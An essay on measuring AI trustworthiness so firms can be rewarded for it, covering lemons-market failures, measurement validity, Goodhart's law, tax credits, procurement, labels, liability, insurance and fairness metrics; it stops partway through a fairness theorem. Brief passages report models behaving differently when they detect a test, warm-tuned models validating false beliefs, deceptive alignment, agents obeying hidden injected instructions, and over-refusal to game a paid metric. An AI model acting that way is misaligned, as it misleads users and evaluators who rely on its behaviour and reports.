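# Measuring AI Trustworthiness So That Firms Can Be Rewarded for It

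## What it means to reward a measured property

The trustworthiness of an AI system is the set of properties, such as fairness, robustness, explainability and honesty, that justify relying on it. The word comes from the "trustworthy computing" programmes of the early 2000s, which dealt with security, privacy, reliability and similar qualities of ordinary software. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) extends that list for systems that learn from data. It adds properties including accuracy on new inputs, robustness (how much the output changes when the input changes), fairness, accountability and explainability, and leaves the list open.

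Governments, buyers and insurers could pay or favour firms whose systems have these properties. An incentive scheme is any arrangement that gives a firm money, market access, legal protection or recognition for meeting stated conditions, such as a tax credit or a product label. To reward trustworthiness this way, someone has to turn a word like "fair" into a number that an official or an underwriter can act on. The number then has to keep measuring that property even when firms earn money by raising it.

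### Why careful firms may go unrewarded

Much of the harm from an AI system falls on people who neither made it nor bought it. When someone uses an image generator to make intimate pictures of a person without consent, the product's price does not reflect the harm to the victim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this as a typical market failure, and adds that a developer who delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes safety research as essentially a public good, because one firm pays large costs up front and its competitors share in the benefit.

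Underinvestment isn't inevitable, though. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model that sells access to several competing firms, each of which can add its own safety training. Competition generally pushes those firms to invest more than would maximise the industry's joint profit. The provider may invest too little, because the access fees it negotiates don't capture the full value of its safety work. The firms' investment can still be too little for society, because accidents affect their decisions only through reputational losses and penalties, and they ignore harm to others that brings neither. The model also leaves out catastrophic risks.

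Buyers often cannot tell a careful product from a careless one. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) works out the consequences for used cars, and *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure* (Autor, 2004) gives a version in round numbers. A good car is worth $2,000 to a buyer and $1,600 to its owner. A lemon, or bad car, is worth $1,000 to a buyer and $800 to its owner. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car ought to be sold. But buyers can't tell which cars are good, so they offer the average value. If 40% of the cars are lemons, the average is 0.6 × 2,000 + 0.4 × 1,000 = $1,600, just enough for the owners of good cars to sell. If half are lemons, the average is $1,500, and the owners of good cars keep them. Buyers then realise that only lemons remain, and the price drops to between $800 and $1,000.

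Akerlof's own example is harsher. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that. At any price *p* up to 2, only cars of quality *p* or less come to market, so their average quality is *p*/2 and a buyer values the average car at three quarters of *p*. Above 2, no better cars come to market, and buyers still value the average car at less than its price, so nobody buys at any price. Even where trade survives, a seller who improves quality mostly raises the group's average, so competitors get most of the return.

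*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), a July paper from the Digital Trust Council, applies this argument to AI. Safety teams, ethics boards and red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses) cost money up front and can slow a release. A careless rival can make the same marketing claims, so buyers discount everyone's equally and the careful firm can't charge a premium. The paper names two further causes of this "trust gap". Evaluators test models and their outputs more than the effects of deployment, and the available measures track harms avoided far better than benefits produced. Both make the market problem worse, because buyers can't reward a difference that nobody can demonstrate.

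For evidence on investors, the paper relies on a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners. Of these, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, 27% felt they had the internal expertise, and 14% rated their own risk-assessment capabilities as good. The investor network Reframe Venture, not the Council, ran the survey with two partner organisations between September 2025 and February 2026 (Fehlinger 2026, *Pioneering VC Survey*). Reframe Venture sought respondents through an open call in its newsletter, so investors who already cared about the subject were probably more likely to answer, which would inflate the 73%. If anything, this makes the 14% more striking, because even sympathetic investors mostly did not rate their own capabilities as good.

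The survey records beliefs about returns, not actual returns. In ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, its research lead also says that large companies' procurement demands are already making responsible AI a sales requirement. That seems to conflict with the claim that the market fails to reward it. Neither text gives prices or sales figures that would settle the matter.

Careful firms have reasons not to publish their results, though in theory they should. Autor shows that if sellers can prove quality at no cost, the best ones do so, and buyers then offer less to those who stay silent. This gives the next best sellers a reason to disclose, and the process repeats until almost everyone has. If proof costs money, some sellers won't disclose. In Autor's example of an art market with a $5,000 appraisal fee, only owners who value their paintings at $10,000 or more pay for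 an appraisal, and the cheaper paintings don't sell at all. According to Papakonstantinou and colleagues, AI firms face a worse version of this problem. A frank account of a system's weaknesses helps regulators, plaintiffs and competitors, while a rival that keeps quiet avoids that harm. Buyers also have little reason to trust an unverified disclosure.

In the car analogy, the owner knows whether the car is a lemon, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI developers can't always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model. Measurement therefore has to produce new knowledge as well as pass on the many things developers know that outsiders don't. Even perfect knowledge would not by itself protect the victim of the image generator, since a buyer who sees that a product harms strangers may still prefer it if it is cheap. A credible label informs buyers,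 but addressing the harm to strangers also requires a payment, a penalty or a rule.

### The chain from property to payment

Any scheme that pays for trustworthiness has to go through the same steps. The table shows them for an invented case, in which a public employer pays a bonus to the vendor of a tool that shortlists job applicants.

| Link | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The quality the payer wants | Fairness between men and women |
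| Indicator | A measurable quantity that serves as evidence of the property | The gap between the shares of qualified men and qualified women whom the tool shortlists |
| Score | A number or grade built from one or more indicators | Points out of 100, combining the gap with other test results |
| Audit | An outside party's examination of whether the reported measurements are true | An auditor reruns the test on applications the vendor has never seen |
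| Reward rule | The function that turns the score into a reward | A fixed bonus at 80 points or more |
| Response | What the firm does once it knows the rule | It repairs the tool, or tunes it to the test |

Later steps in the chain don't correct an earlier error. The auditor can confirm that the gap is two percentage points, but if that gap is a poor measure of fairness, the payment still rewards the wrong thing. The auditor comes from outside because, as *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) points out, organisations that evaluate their own systems have commercial reasons to deploy them.

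### Inputs, processes, outputs and outcomes

Designers of a scheme also have to choose how close to the actual harm or benefit they measure.

*Inputs* are what a firm puts in, such as money spent on safety or the size of its safety team. Accountants can check them, and a government can pay for them before any result exists, which suits research that also benefits competitors. But safety doesn't rise in proportion to spending. Tsoy's model, which borrows from the scaling laws of machine learning, writes a firm's cost per unit of production as *a* + *b*/*n*ᵝ, where *n* is the effective amount of safety-training data, *a* is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, and *b*/*n*ᵝ is the avoidable cost of accidents. If β were 0.5, doubling the data (and with it the budget) would remove only about 29% of that avoidable cost. An extra million therefore improves safety much more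 at a firm that has done little safety training than at one that has done a lot. A firm can also cut inputs after being paid for them. Papakonstantinou and colleagues recall that Meta disbanded its responsible-AI team and Microsoft eliminated its Ethics & Society division.

*Processes* are the procedures a firm follows, such as a risk-management system with named owners, a register of hazards and rules for stopping a release. A payer can examine these before anyone gets hurt, even for a product so new that no good test exists. They can mislead, though, because a firm with sound paperwork can still make an unsafe product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management remains limited, so a scheme that pays for process may reward procedures that don't make products safer.

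*Outputs* are results under test conditions, such as benchmark scores, the share of harmful requests a model refuses, or the shortlisting gap in the table. They are an obvious basis for rewards because they cost relatively little to measure, can be repeated, and allow comparison between firms. But a test can miss the behaviour that matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about the same on benchmarks as more reliable models. A bonus tied to those benchmarks would have been about the same for both kinds of model. More capable models can also detect a test and behave differently during it.

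*Outcomes* are the harms and benefits of actual use, such as injured patients, wrongly rejected applicants and hours saved. The payer ultimately cares about these, but they arrive late and depend on users and circumstances as well as on the product, so a firm may earn or lose a reward through luck. Measuring outcomes also requires monitoring. *The Watchtower Imperative* reports that fewer than half of organisations actively monitor the AI systems they run, and that only 9% of AI tools registered with the US medical regulator, the FDA, include a plan for surveillance after deployment. With so little monitoring, a low count of reported harms may reflect a safe product or an inattentive firm, so paying for low counts would reward inattention. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) notes that developers already have a reputational reason to keep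 incidents to themselves, especially if they can't trust competitors to report theirs.

### Repeatable, right, and right once money depends on it

Whichever of these a scheme measures, the measurement needs to be both reliable and valid, two qualities that social scientists have long distinguished. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) phrases reliability as the question "can it be repeated?" and validity as "is it right?"

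Jacobs and Wallach's example of poor reliability is a New York teacher whom a statistical model of teaching quality scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching quality is unlikely to change that much in a year, so the score was mostly measuring something else. Construct validity is the degree to which an indicator measures the property it is named after. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea to the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl in 1955. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate it with American software that picks patients for extra care. Many such models use the cost of a patient's care as a measure of need. Because of structural racism, Black patients had incurred very different costs from white patients with the same needs, so even a model that predicted costs perfectly could misjudge need. In one model, Black patients made up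 only 18% of those selected.

The two failures correspond to two kinds of error. A measurement equals the true value plus a systematic error and a random error. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) links random error to reliability and systematic error to validity. Averaging more tests reduces the random error but not the systematic error. A payer will therefore reward some firms by luck in a given year because of random error, and will reward the wrong firms every year if the systematic error isn't corrected.

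AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring method, have a mixed record on both. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This matters more for bonuses than for research leaderboards. If a bonus starts at 80 points, nobody can tell without such estimates or tests whether a firm scoring 79 is really worse than one scoring 81. Coverage is also uneven. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a mapping of 194,955 benchmark questions onto the capabilities listed under the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% went to the tendency to make things up, and none went to capabilities such as evading human oversight.

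A valid indicator can also stop being valid once someone pays for it. Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials use it for control. Goodhart's law generalizes this to say that a measure tends to lose its link to the underlying property once it becomes a target. Suppose that, when no money is at stake, firms whose models refuse more harmful requests are also more careful in general, because their care leads to the refusals. If a government then pays for each refusal, a firm can get paid without being careful by shipping a model that refuses half of all requests, including harmless ones.

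A good proxy that gets worse because people pursue it is different from a proxy that was bad from the start, although the two look much alike afterwards. Papakonstantinou and colleagues make this distinction about social media companies, which pursued user engagement. In their view, engagement was never a good proxy for wellbeing, so pursuing it didn't corrupt a good measure. A payer who has picked a bad proxy needs another one, but a payer whose good proxy is getting worse may be able to protect it, for instance by using test items that developers haven't seen.

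### The model, the deployed system and the firm

"Trustworthy AI" can refer to a trained model, the product built around it, or the company responsible. Wing gives the example of a self-driving car, whose engineers might show that its vision model is robust to altered images. Passengers, however, need the whole car to be safe on real roads, among traffic and pedestrians. Wing considers it an open research question how a property proved for a component carries over to the system that contains it.

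Judging whether a firm is trustworthy requires a different kind of evidence. Avin and colleagues point out that trust in an artefact rests mainly on competence and reliability, while trust in people and institutions also rests on motives and integrity. No benchmark measures motives or integrity, and their proposals mostly leave motives out. A payer can instead observe the firm's conduct, such as whether it reports its incidents and lets outside auditors in.

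A reward may require evidence at all three levels because it goes to a firm. In Tsoy's example, a travel agency's chatbot, built on another company's model, gives customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The fault may lie in how the agency set up the chatbot, even if the model passed its provider's tests, or it may lie in the model and recur at every other agency that uses it. Either way, the agency decides whether to monitor the chatbot, correct it and keep the corrected version running after receiving the bonus. A scheme based only on the model's score would pay an agency the same whether or not it read its customers' complaints.

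## The reward schemes and what each needs measured

A firm could be rewarded for trustworthy AI with lower taxes, government contracts, a label, a stronger position in court, better insurance terms or a better reputation. Some of these rewards exist and others are proposals. They also differ in what has to be measured first, from a line in the firm's accounts to the behaviour of a deployed system.

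### Tax credits

*AI Security Tax Incentive*, a memo from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a tax credit for AI developers worth 25% of what they spend on qualifying research. In March 2025 the group began pressing Republicans to include the credit in that year's budget package (Axios, 2025), but it remains a proposal. Eight kinds of research would qualify: security against attacks, alignment with human values, transparency, governance, data privacy, robustness and fail-safe mechanisms, fairness, and collaboration between humans and AI.

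To claim the credit, a developer must spend more on this research than it did the year before. It must also publish the findings, with redactions where security requires them, and keep a public policy on how it will manage risk. Haykel, in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, adds that the policy must include if-then commitments, which set out what the developer will do if a model crosses a dangerous threshold. The memo recommends that the scheme expire after ten years. The Treasury and the tax authority, the IRS, would run it, which would require checking spending and documents but not testing models.

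Haykel illustrates the sums with an invented developer, Matrix, which earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. Haykel describes a quarter of that spending, $10 million, both as the product of a tax credit and as the "tax-exempt portion" of Matrix's income, but a credit and an exemption would save Matrix different amounts. At the US federal corporate rate of 21%, Matrix would owe $210 million without either. A credit would take $10 million off that bill, which is 25% of the research spending. An exemption would instead take $10 million off Matrix's taxable income, saving it $2.1 million in tax, or 5.25% of the research spending.

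The credit can subsidise existing work despite the rising-spending condition, which Haykel says ensures that it encourages new research instead. In the example, the 25% applies to the whole $40 million, not just the increase. If Matrix had spent $39 million the year before, it would collect $10 million for adding $1 million, but if it had spent $40 million, it would collect nothing.

The condition also favours small annual increases, because each year's spending becomes the next year's baseline. Starting from $40 million, a firm that spends $41 million, $42 million and $43 million over three years earns $31.5 million in credits. A firm that spends $80 million in an urgent year and then returns to $40 million for two years earns only $20 million, although it does more research. Paying only for the increase would at least reduce Matrix's credit for spending an extra $1 million from $10 million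 to $250,000.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in *Racing to Safety* (2026), also propose a credit for safety research. They estimate that AI labs spend tens to hundreds of dollars on more powerful systems for every dollar they spend on safety. Their plan adds a credit for buyers and a way to take benefits back.

*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) describes how the buyers' credit might work. The title is Arbel's term for positive incentives that use market forces to promote safety, whereas traditional regulation relies on mandates and penalties. A business that subscribed to a certified AI service might get a 10% tax credit on each token, the unit of text by which AI companies bill. A certified service priced at $1.11 would then cost the buyer about the same as an uncertified one at $1.00. This would let careful firms charge a premium, which they can't do in a market for lemons.

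It would also require far more measurement than the research credit. Arbel wants the certificate to cover robustness to adversarial inputs, interpretable reasoning, safeguards against autonomous misuse and resistance to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other goals. Arbel concedes that a comprehensive set of criteria may not exist yet, and would start with common-sense requirements and update them once or twice a year. The precedent is the American tax advantage for energy-efficient goods, which led Korean appliance makers and Japanese carmakers to redesign products for the US market. But there is no unit or meter for resistance to deceptive alignment, as there is for an appliance's energy use.

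Under the remaining part of the plan, the government would recapture tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety. This partly corrects the weakness of paying for inputs, since a firm that collects the credit and then releases a dangerous product would have to return it. Recapture would require someone to define a safety failure and trace it to the developer. Recapture alone is a limited threat, because a firm can't lose more than it received, and a firm that never claimed the credit has nothing to lose. The article's 2025 draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, also included graduated tax surcharges, which could reach such firms.

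### Government purchasing

South Korea has already written a preference for trustworthy AI into law. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The preference applies to "high-impact" AI, which the Act defines as systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed areas such as medical devices, hiring and loans (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, 2025).

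*The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (Vietnam's Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal, 2025) summarises the Act's provisions on certification and impact assessment. Under Article 30, the science ministry may support voluntary certification and help small firms pay for it. Providers of high-impact AI should try to obtain certification before launch, and state agencies must give priority consideration to certified products. Article 35 gives the same priority to products whose providers have assessed their effect on fundamental rights. This is a weak reward because, as the Brussels think tank ECIPE points out, the Act does not explicitly require anyone to use certified systems. An agency can therefore consider a certified product first and still buy a cheaper uncertified one.

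A certificate under Article 30 proves different things depending on which body issues it. Article 35 is less demanding. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by the US think tank ITIF, explains that the draft decree proposed that an assessment cover the affected groups, the rights at risk, the likely impacts and the plans to reduce them, and that a firm could do this in-house. A vendor therefore earns the preference by completing an assessment, whatever it finds. ITIF criticises the Act's duties for high-impact AI because they focus on paperwork instead of results, and recommends performance standards and tests of systems already in use.

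Under a later amendment, agencies were due to give priority to AI products in general from 21 July 2026, as Asia Business Daily's *Amendment to AI Framework Act Enforcement Decree Prepared* reported. The draft rules have an industry association confirm that a product uses AI, but not that it is trustworthy. Officials are also not liable for losses from such purchases unless they acted with intent or gross negligence. Certified products keep their advantage over uncertified ones, but uncertified AI products now have an advantage over ordinary software.

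Arbel proposes an American counterpart, an "AI Safety Charter". Firms that show leadership in safety would get priority in federal procurement, faster security clearances, simpler compliance and access to government datasets. Arbel doesn't settle how an official would measure leadership.

### Labels

With a label, the firm typically pays for the assessment and earns the money back only if buyers choose its product or pay more for it as a result. Two labels already in use are the Digital Trust Label, developed by the Swiss Digital Initiative, and IEEE CertifAIEd, run by the standards arm of the engineering association IEEE. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared both with eight other governance instruments, including laws, benchmarks and standards. They rated both labels strong on measurement and assurance, but only partial on real-world impact and on coverage of a system's life from design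 to use.

The Digital Trust Label was the only one of the ten to get a strong rating as a market signal, because it gives consumers a recognised mark and has documented value in procurement. IEEE CertifAIEd got a partial rating. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, got none, although its assurance is strong. These ratings are informed opinions based on desk research, and the researchers have a stake in finding gaps because they go on to propose a new kind of certification. They also found that none of the ten requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves, which is easy to check against the instruments themselves.

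A label can become much more powerful without a change in the law. SOC 2, an auditing standard for how service companies protect customer data, was voluntary, but many suppliers had little choice once large buyers began to demand it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want AI certification to follow this route. They accept that a label may change nothing if buyers care more about price or convenience, so they would build it into procurement rules, investors' checks and insurance pricing.

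### Legal protection

A legal defence rewards a firm by making it harder to win a case against it. The state spends nothing up front, but people harmed by the AI may bear part of the cost.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, a prominent American example, required companies that use AI for consequential decisions, such as hiring or lending, to take reasonable care. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that companies could show this by maintaining a risk-management programme consistent with a framework from NIST, the US standards agency. A court would have examined the programme rather than the AI's decisions.

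The defence never took effect. Colorado had postponed the Act to 30 June 2026, and on 14 May the governor signed a law to repeal and replace it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new law is due to apply from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that the new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the duty to run a risk programme and the affirmative defences, which would have let a defendant escape liability even for a proven violation.

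Texas does have a defence in force. Its AI law took effect on 1 January 2026 and protects a firm that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if it substantially complies with NIST's framework or another recognised one. The defence again rewards process, although it also requires the firm to find the problem itself.

Connecticut is trying something closer to a test of results. UConn's *2026 Legislative Session Summary* (2026) describes a new law that requires the state's Department of Consumer Protection to run a pilot of independent third-party verification. In a statement published by Fathom, which promotes this model, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield describes a system in which the government sets safety outcomes, licensed experts verify whether a company meets them, and companies volunteer because verification benefits them. Virginia has so far only commissioned a study.

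### Insurance

Insurers have a direct reason to measure trustworthiness, because they pay when a system fails. Fortune (2025) reported in July that the startup AIUC had launched with a standard called AIUC-1, audits against it, and liability cover for AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs became the first to obtain a policy backed by the standard, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*.

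Certification tests a system against more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures. The scenarios draw on real incidents, such as agents inventing facts or obeying instructions an attacker has hidden in a document. They cover data privacy, safety, security, reliability, accountability and societal impact. Unlike the tax credit and the Colorado defence, the scheme measures how the product behaves.

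The reward is access to insurance cover, which may be growing in value. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Insurance Business) reports that since January 2026 a standard form has let insurers exclude injury and property damage caused by generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. Other insurers have added explicit AI cover. A firm that loses protection under its ordinary policy has more reason to seek a certificate that gets that protection back.

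To set a premium, though, an underwriter has to predict claims. If an agent fails one test in a thousand, the underwriter still needs to know how often real customers create similar situations and what each failure costs. Estimating that takes past claims data, and this kind of insurance is too new to have much.

Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* notes that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors and uses the standard to price policies. Mindgard, itself a security vendor, cites media reports that AIUC isn't a licensed insurer and earns commission while a partner pays the claims. If so, AIUC doesn't bear the full loss when its tests miss something.

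### Recognition

Arbel also proposes rewards that cost almost nothing. A "Presidential Frontier AI Safety Medal" would go to perhaps three organisations a year for breakthrough safety research, if they published certain practices or tools. A public leaderboard would show which organisations solve recognised safety challenges first. Judges for the medal would have to assess the quality of research, and the leaderboard's operator would have to decide which challenges count and when someone has solved one.

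The medal is modelled on the Baldrige award for quality, which the US government created in 1987. The award carries no cash, but an analysis for NIST estimated its benefits at roughly 820 times its costs. Arbel's other example is a workplace-safety programme that gives its members a flag to fly. Their injury rates are about 50% below their industries' averages. Neither figure is strong evidence that honours change behaviour, because NIST commissioned the analysis of its own programme, and workplaces that are already safe are more likely to join the safety programme. Arbel also argues that prestige is harder to game than money.

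### Why spending and procedures are the usual triggers

| Scheme | Who gives the reward | Trigger | Kind of evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research credit (Americans for Responsible Innovation) | US Treasury | Rising research spending, publication, a public risk policy | Inputs and processes | Proposed |
| Buyers' credit (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel) | US Treasury | Purchase of a certified system | Outputs, criteria unwritten | Proposed |
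| Recapture (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel) | Reward withdrawn by US Treasury | A finding that a developer is unsafe | Outcomes, in part | Proposed |
| Korea, Article 30 | State agencies | Certification | Depends on the certifier | In force |
| Korea, Article 35 | State agencies | A completed impact assessment | Processes | In force |
| Digital Trust Label, IEEE CertifAIEd | Buyers | Assessment against the label's criteria | Mixed, with no proof of benefit | In use |
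| Colorado defence | Courts | A recognised risk programme | Processes | Repealed |
| Texas defence | Courts | Self-discovered violation and a recognised framework | Mostly processes | In force |
| AIUC-1 | Insurers | Certification | Largely outputs | In use |
| Medal and leaderboard (Arbel) | Government, attestation body | Research achievements | Outputs | Proposed |

When a government or an advocate has written precise terms for a government scheme, the reward nearly always depends on spending, a document or a programme. Tests of the product itself appear mainly in private schemes and in proposals without written criteria.

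Part of the reason is timing, since a tax authority has to decide each year, often before anyone knows whether the research worked. Firms also prefer conditions they control, because a company can plan to spend $41 million but can't promise a discovery. Officials can also use skills they already have. The 2025 draft of Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's article counts the IRS's experience with research credits as an advantage, and a judge can compare a risk programme with a published framework without knowing how to test a language model.

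The lack of good output measures is harder to fix. Arbel notes that many safety benchmarks correlate heavily with capability (how well a system performs tasks in general), so gains in capability can be mistaken for gains in safety. A bonus tied to such a benchmark would pay firms for building more capable models, which they already want to do.

Rewarding inputs raises a similar problem, because someone has to decide which research is about safety. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count as alignment, but it also makes the product easier to sell. Arbel replies that labs already have enough incentive to invest in capability, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy would be irrational, especially given the risk to their reputation. But a lab could easily collect the 25% subsidy without diverting anything, by describing more of its existing research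 plans as safety. Arbel also proposes auditing firms' claims, which addresses this problem more directly.

### Whether rewards are the right tool

A research credit would give public money to some of the world's richest companies. Arbel defends this by pointing to the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, a US law that gave tax credits for work on rare diseases. Drug companies already had money, but the credit changed which projects they funded. Regulators have since approved hundreds of drugs for these diseases. Arbel argues that AI labs have a similar allocation problem, citing OpenAI, which publicly committed 20% of the computing power it had secured to a safety team but gave the team only 1% to 2%.

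A 25% credit lowers the price of a dollar of safety research to 75 cents, which could change a close decision. But a published paper on AI safety doesn't have to pass a test like the one for orphan drugs. A company couldn't sell an orphan drug until the regulator had judged that it worked, so taxpayers could see whether the credit produced medicines. Also, if the safety credit applies to total spending, as it does for Matrix, most of it pays for research the lab was already doing.

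South Korea directs its help with certification to small firms. ITIF objects to the Act's general preference for small firms because large firms make most AI investments. That argument is good for frontier research, which small firms can seldom afford, but weaker for certificates, because a fixed assessment fee is a heavier burden for a company with ten employees.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues raise a different worry, that a minimum standard becomes a maximum because firms gain nothing by exceeding it. They are criticizing existing regulation and standards, but any reward with a single pass mark has the same flaw. They propose tiers, like the four levels of the green-building scheme LEED. A developer could get an AI system into the lowest tier with evidence it already has, and into higher tiers by demonstrating real benefits to users. Firms in the top tier would still have no reason to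 improve, so the thresholds would have to rise as measurement improved.

They argue this is feasible because leading labs already keep test results, monitoring logs and incident records, which an outside body could standardise and verify. That is plausible for the lowest tier, but the higher tiers need evidence of outcomes, and the same paper describes monitoring after deployment as largely absent.

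Many critics would rather have governments require safety, or make firms pay for the harm they cause. Arbel's reply is partly political. American policymakers see AI as a race with China, industry resists even light rules, and a tax credit doesn't require senators to vote to restrict US companies. Colorado's repeal fits this account. But the choice between rewards and mandates is partly a product of American politics. South Korea put incentives and duties into the same Act, with fines of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) for breaches such as not telling users they are dealing with AI.

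Arbel also argues that rewards help prepare for later mandates. Nobody yet knows what the AI equivalent of the seat belt is, so governments can't write a rule requiring it. Subsidised research might find it, and practices that leading firms adopt for a reward could later define "reasonable care" in negligence cases. Papakonstantinou and colleagues make a related argument for certification, which can give buyers a signal while legislators are still writing the law and can later verify compliance with it.

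Arbel's main historical example only modestly supports this. Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959, nine years before US law required belts in new cars, let competitors use it, and built a famous brand on safety. But Volvo did so without a tax credit, and Ford had offered seat belts three years earlier and gained no competitive edge.

Arbel's claim that these measures have little downside is more plausible for a medal than for a tax credit, because Matrix could spend the $10 million it saves on making its next model more powerful. Whether the public gains then depends on how much extra safety research the credit produced, which the tax return doesn't show.

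Liability requires less measurement than a reward in one respect, because a court has to establish only a particular harm and its cause after the event, while a reward needs an indicator that predicts harm across all of a product's users. But the court's judgment comes too late to prevent the harm, and proving the cause can be difficult. Some rewards also depend on liability for their value. A company buys liability insurance because it could lose a lawsuit, and Colorado's defence was useful only while the state planned to enforce a duty of care.

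## Measuring fairness

A public employer that pays a bonus for fair shortlisting has to define fairness in numbers. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) describes fairness as the absence of bias that could result in unfair or unequal treatment. This definition covers both individuals and groups, but an auditor can't calculate anything from it. Researchers and regulators instead use formulas that often conflict, so which firms get paid depends on the formula chosen.

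### Four definitions and one example

Suppose a hiring tool screens two groups of 100 applicants. Group A has 50 qualified members and group B has 20. In each group the tool approves 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones. It therefore approves 45 applicants in group A (40 qualified and 5 unqualified) and 24 in group B (16 qualified and 8 unqualified).

In the formulas below, *D* = 1 means the tool approves an applicant, *Y* = 1 means the applicant is qualified, and *G* is the applicant's group. P(*D* = 1 | *G* = A) is the share of group A that the tool approves.

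The *selection-rate ratio* divides the lower of those shares by the higher. Here it is P(*D* = 1 | *G* = B) / P(*D* = 1 | *G* = A) = 0.24/0.45 = 0.53. Under the four-fifths rule, US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice harms a group. The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination.

*Equalised odds* requires the tool to treat equally qualified people alike on average. P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1) and P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0) must each be the same in both groups. The tool meets this condition because these probabilities are 80% and 10%, respectively, in both groups.

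*Predictive parity* requires the tool's precision, the share of approved applicants who are qualified, to be equal in both groups. Precision is P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1), which is 40/45 = 89% in group A and 16/24 = 67% in group B, so the tool fails this criterion.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork et al., 2012) proposed *individual fairness*, which compares people instead of groups and requires that similar applicants have similar chances. If *f*(*x*) is the probability that the tool approves applicant *x*, then |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| must not exceed *d*(*x*, *y*), a measure of how much two applicants differ in ways that matter for the job. Someone has to define *d*, and much of the dispute about fairness becomes a dispute about that definition, such as whether a candidate with a five-year career break counts as similar to one without. The group totals are not enough to determine whether the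 tool is fair in this sense.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants approved | 45% | 24% | Ratio of 0.53, fails the four-fifths rule |
| Share of qualified applicants approved | 80% | 80% | Equal |
| Share of unqualified applicants approved | 10% | 10% | Equal, so equalised odds holds |
| Share of approved applicants who are qualified | 89% | 67% | Fails predictive parity |

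### Why the definitions conflict

A better engineer couldn't repair this tool so that it passed every test. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains why with a single equation. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified, also called its base rate. Let TPR be the share of qualified applicants approved, FPR the share of unqualified applicants approved, and PPV the precision. Among approved applicants, the ratio of unqualified to qualified people is (1 − PPV)/PPV. It is also (1 − *p*) × FPR divided by *p* × TPR. Setting these equal and rearranging gives

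FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

For group A this is 1 × 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.1, and for group B it is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1. If the groups have the same TPR and FPR but different base rates, their precision has to differ, unless the tool never approves an unqualified applicant, in which case its precision is 100% in every group.

Suppose the employer requires 89% precision in both groups and still wants the tool to approve 80% of qualified applicants. The equation implies that the tool can then approve only 2.5% of group B's unqualified applicants, or two people instead of eight. Group B's approvals fall from 24 to 18, and the selection-rate ratio falls from 0.53 to 0.40. The tool now satisfies predictive parity, but it violates equalised odds and is further from meeting the four-fifths rule.

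*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a related result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. The result involves three conditions. The first is calibration within groups, which means that if the tool gives some members of a group a 70% chance of being qualified, about 70% of them are. The second is that qualified people get the same average score in both groups, and the third is that unqualified people get the same average score in both groups.

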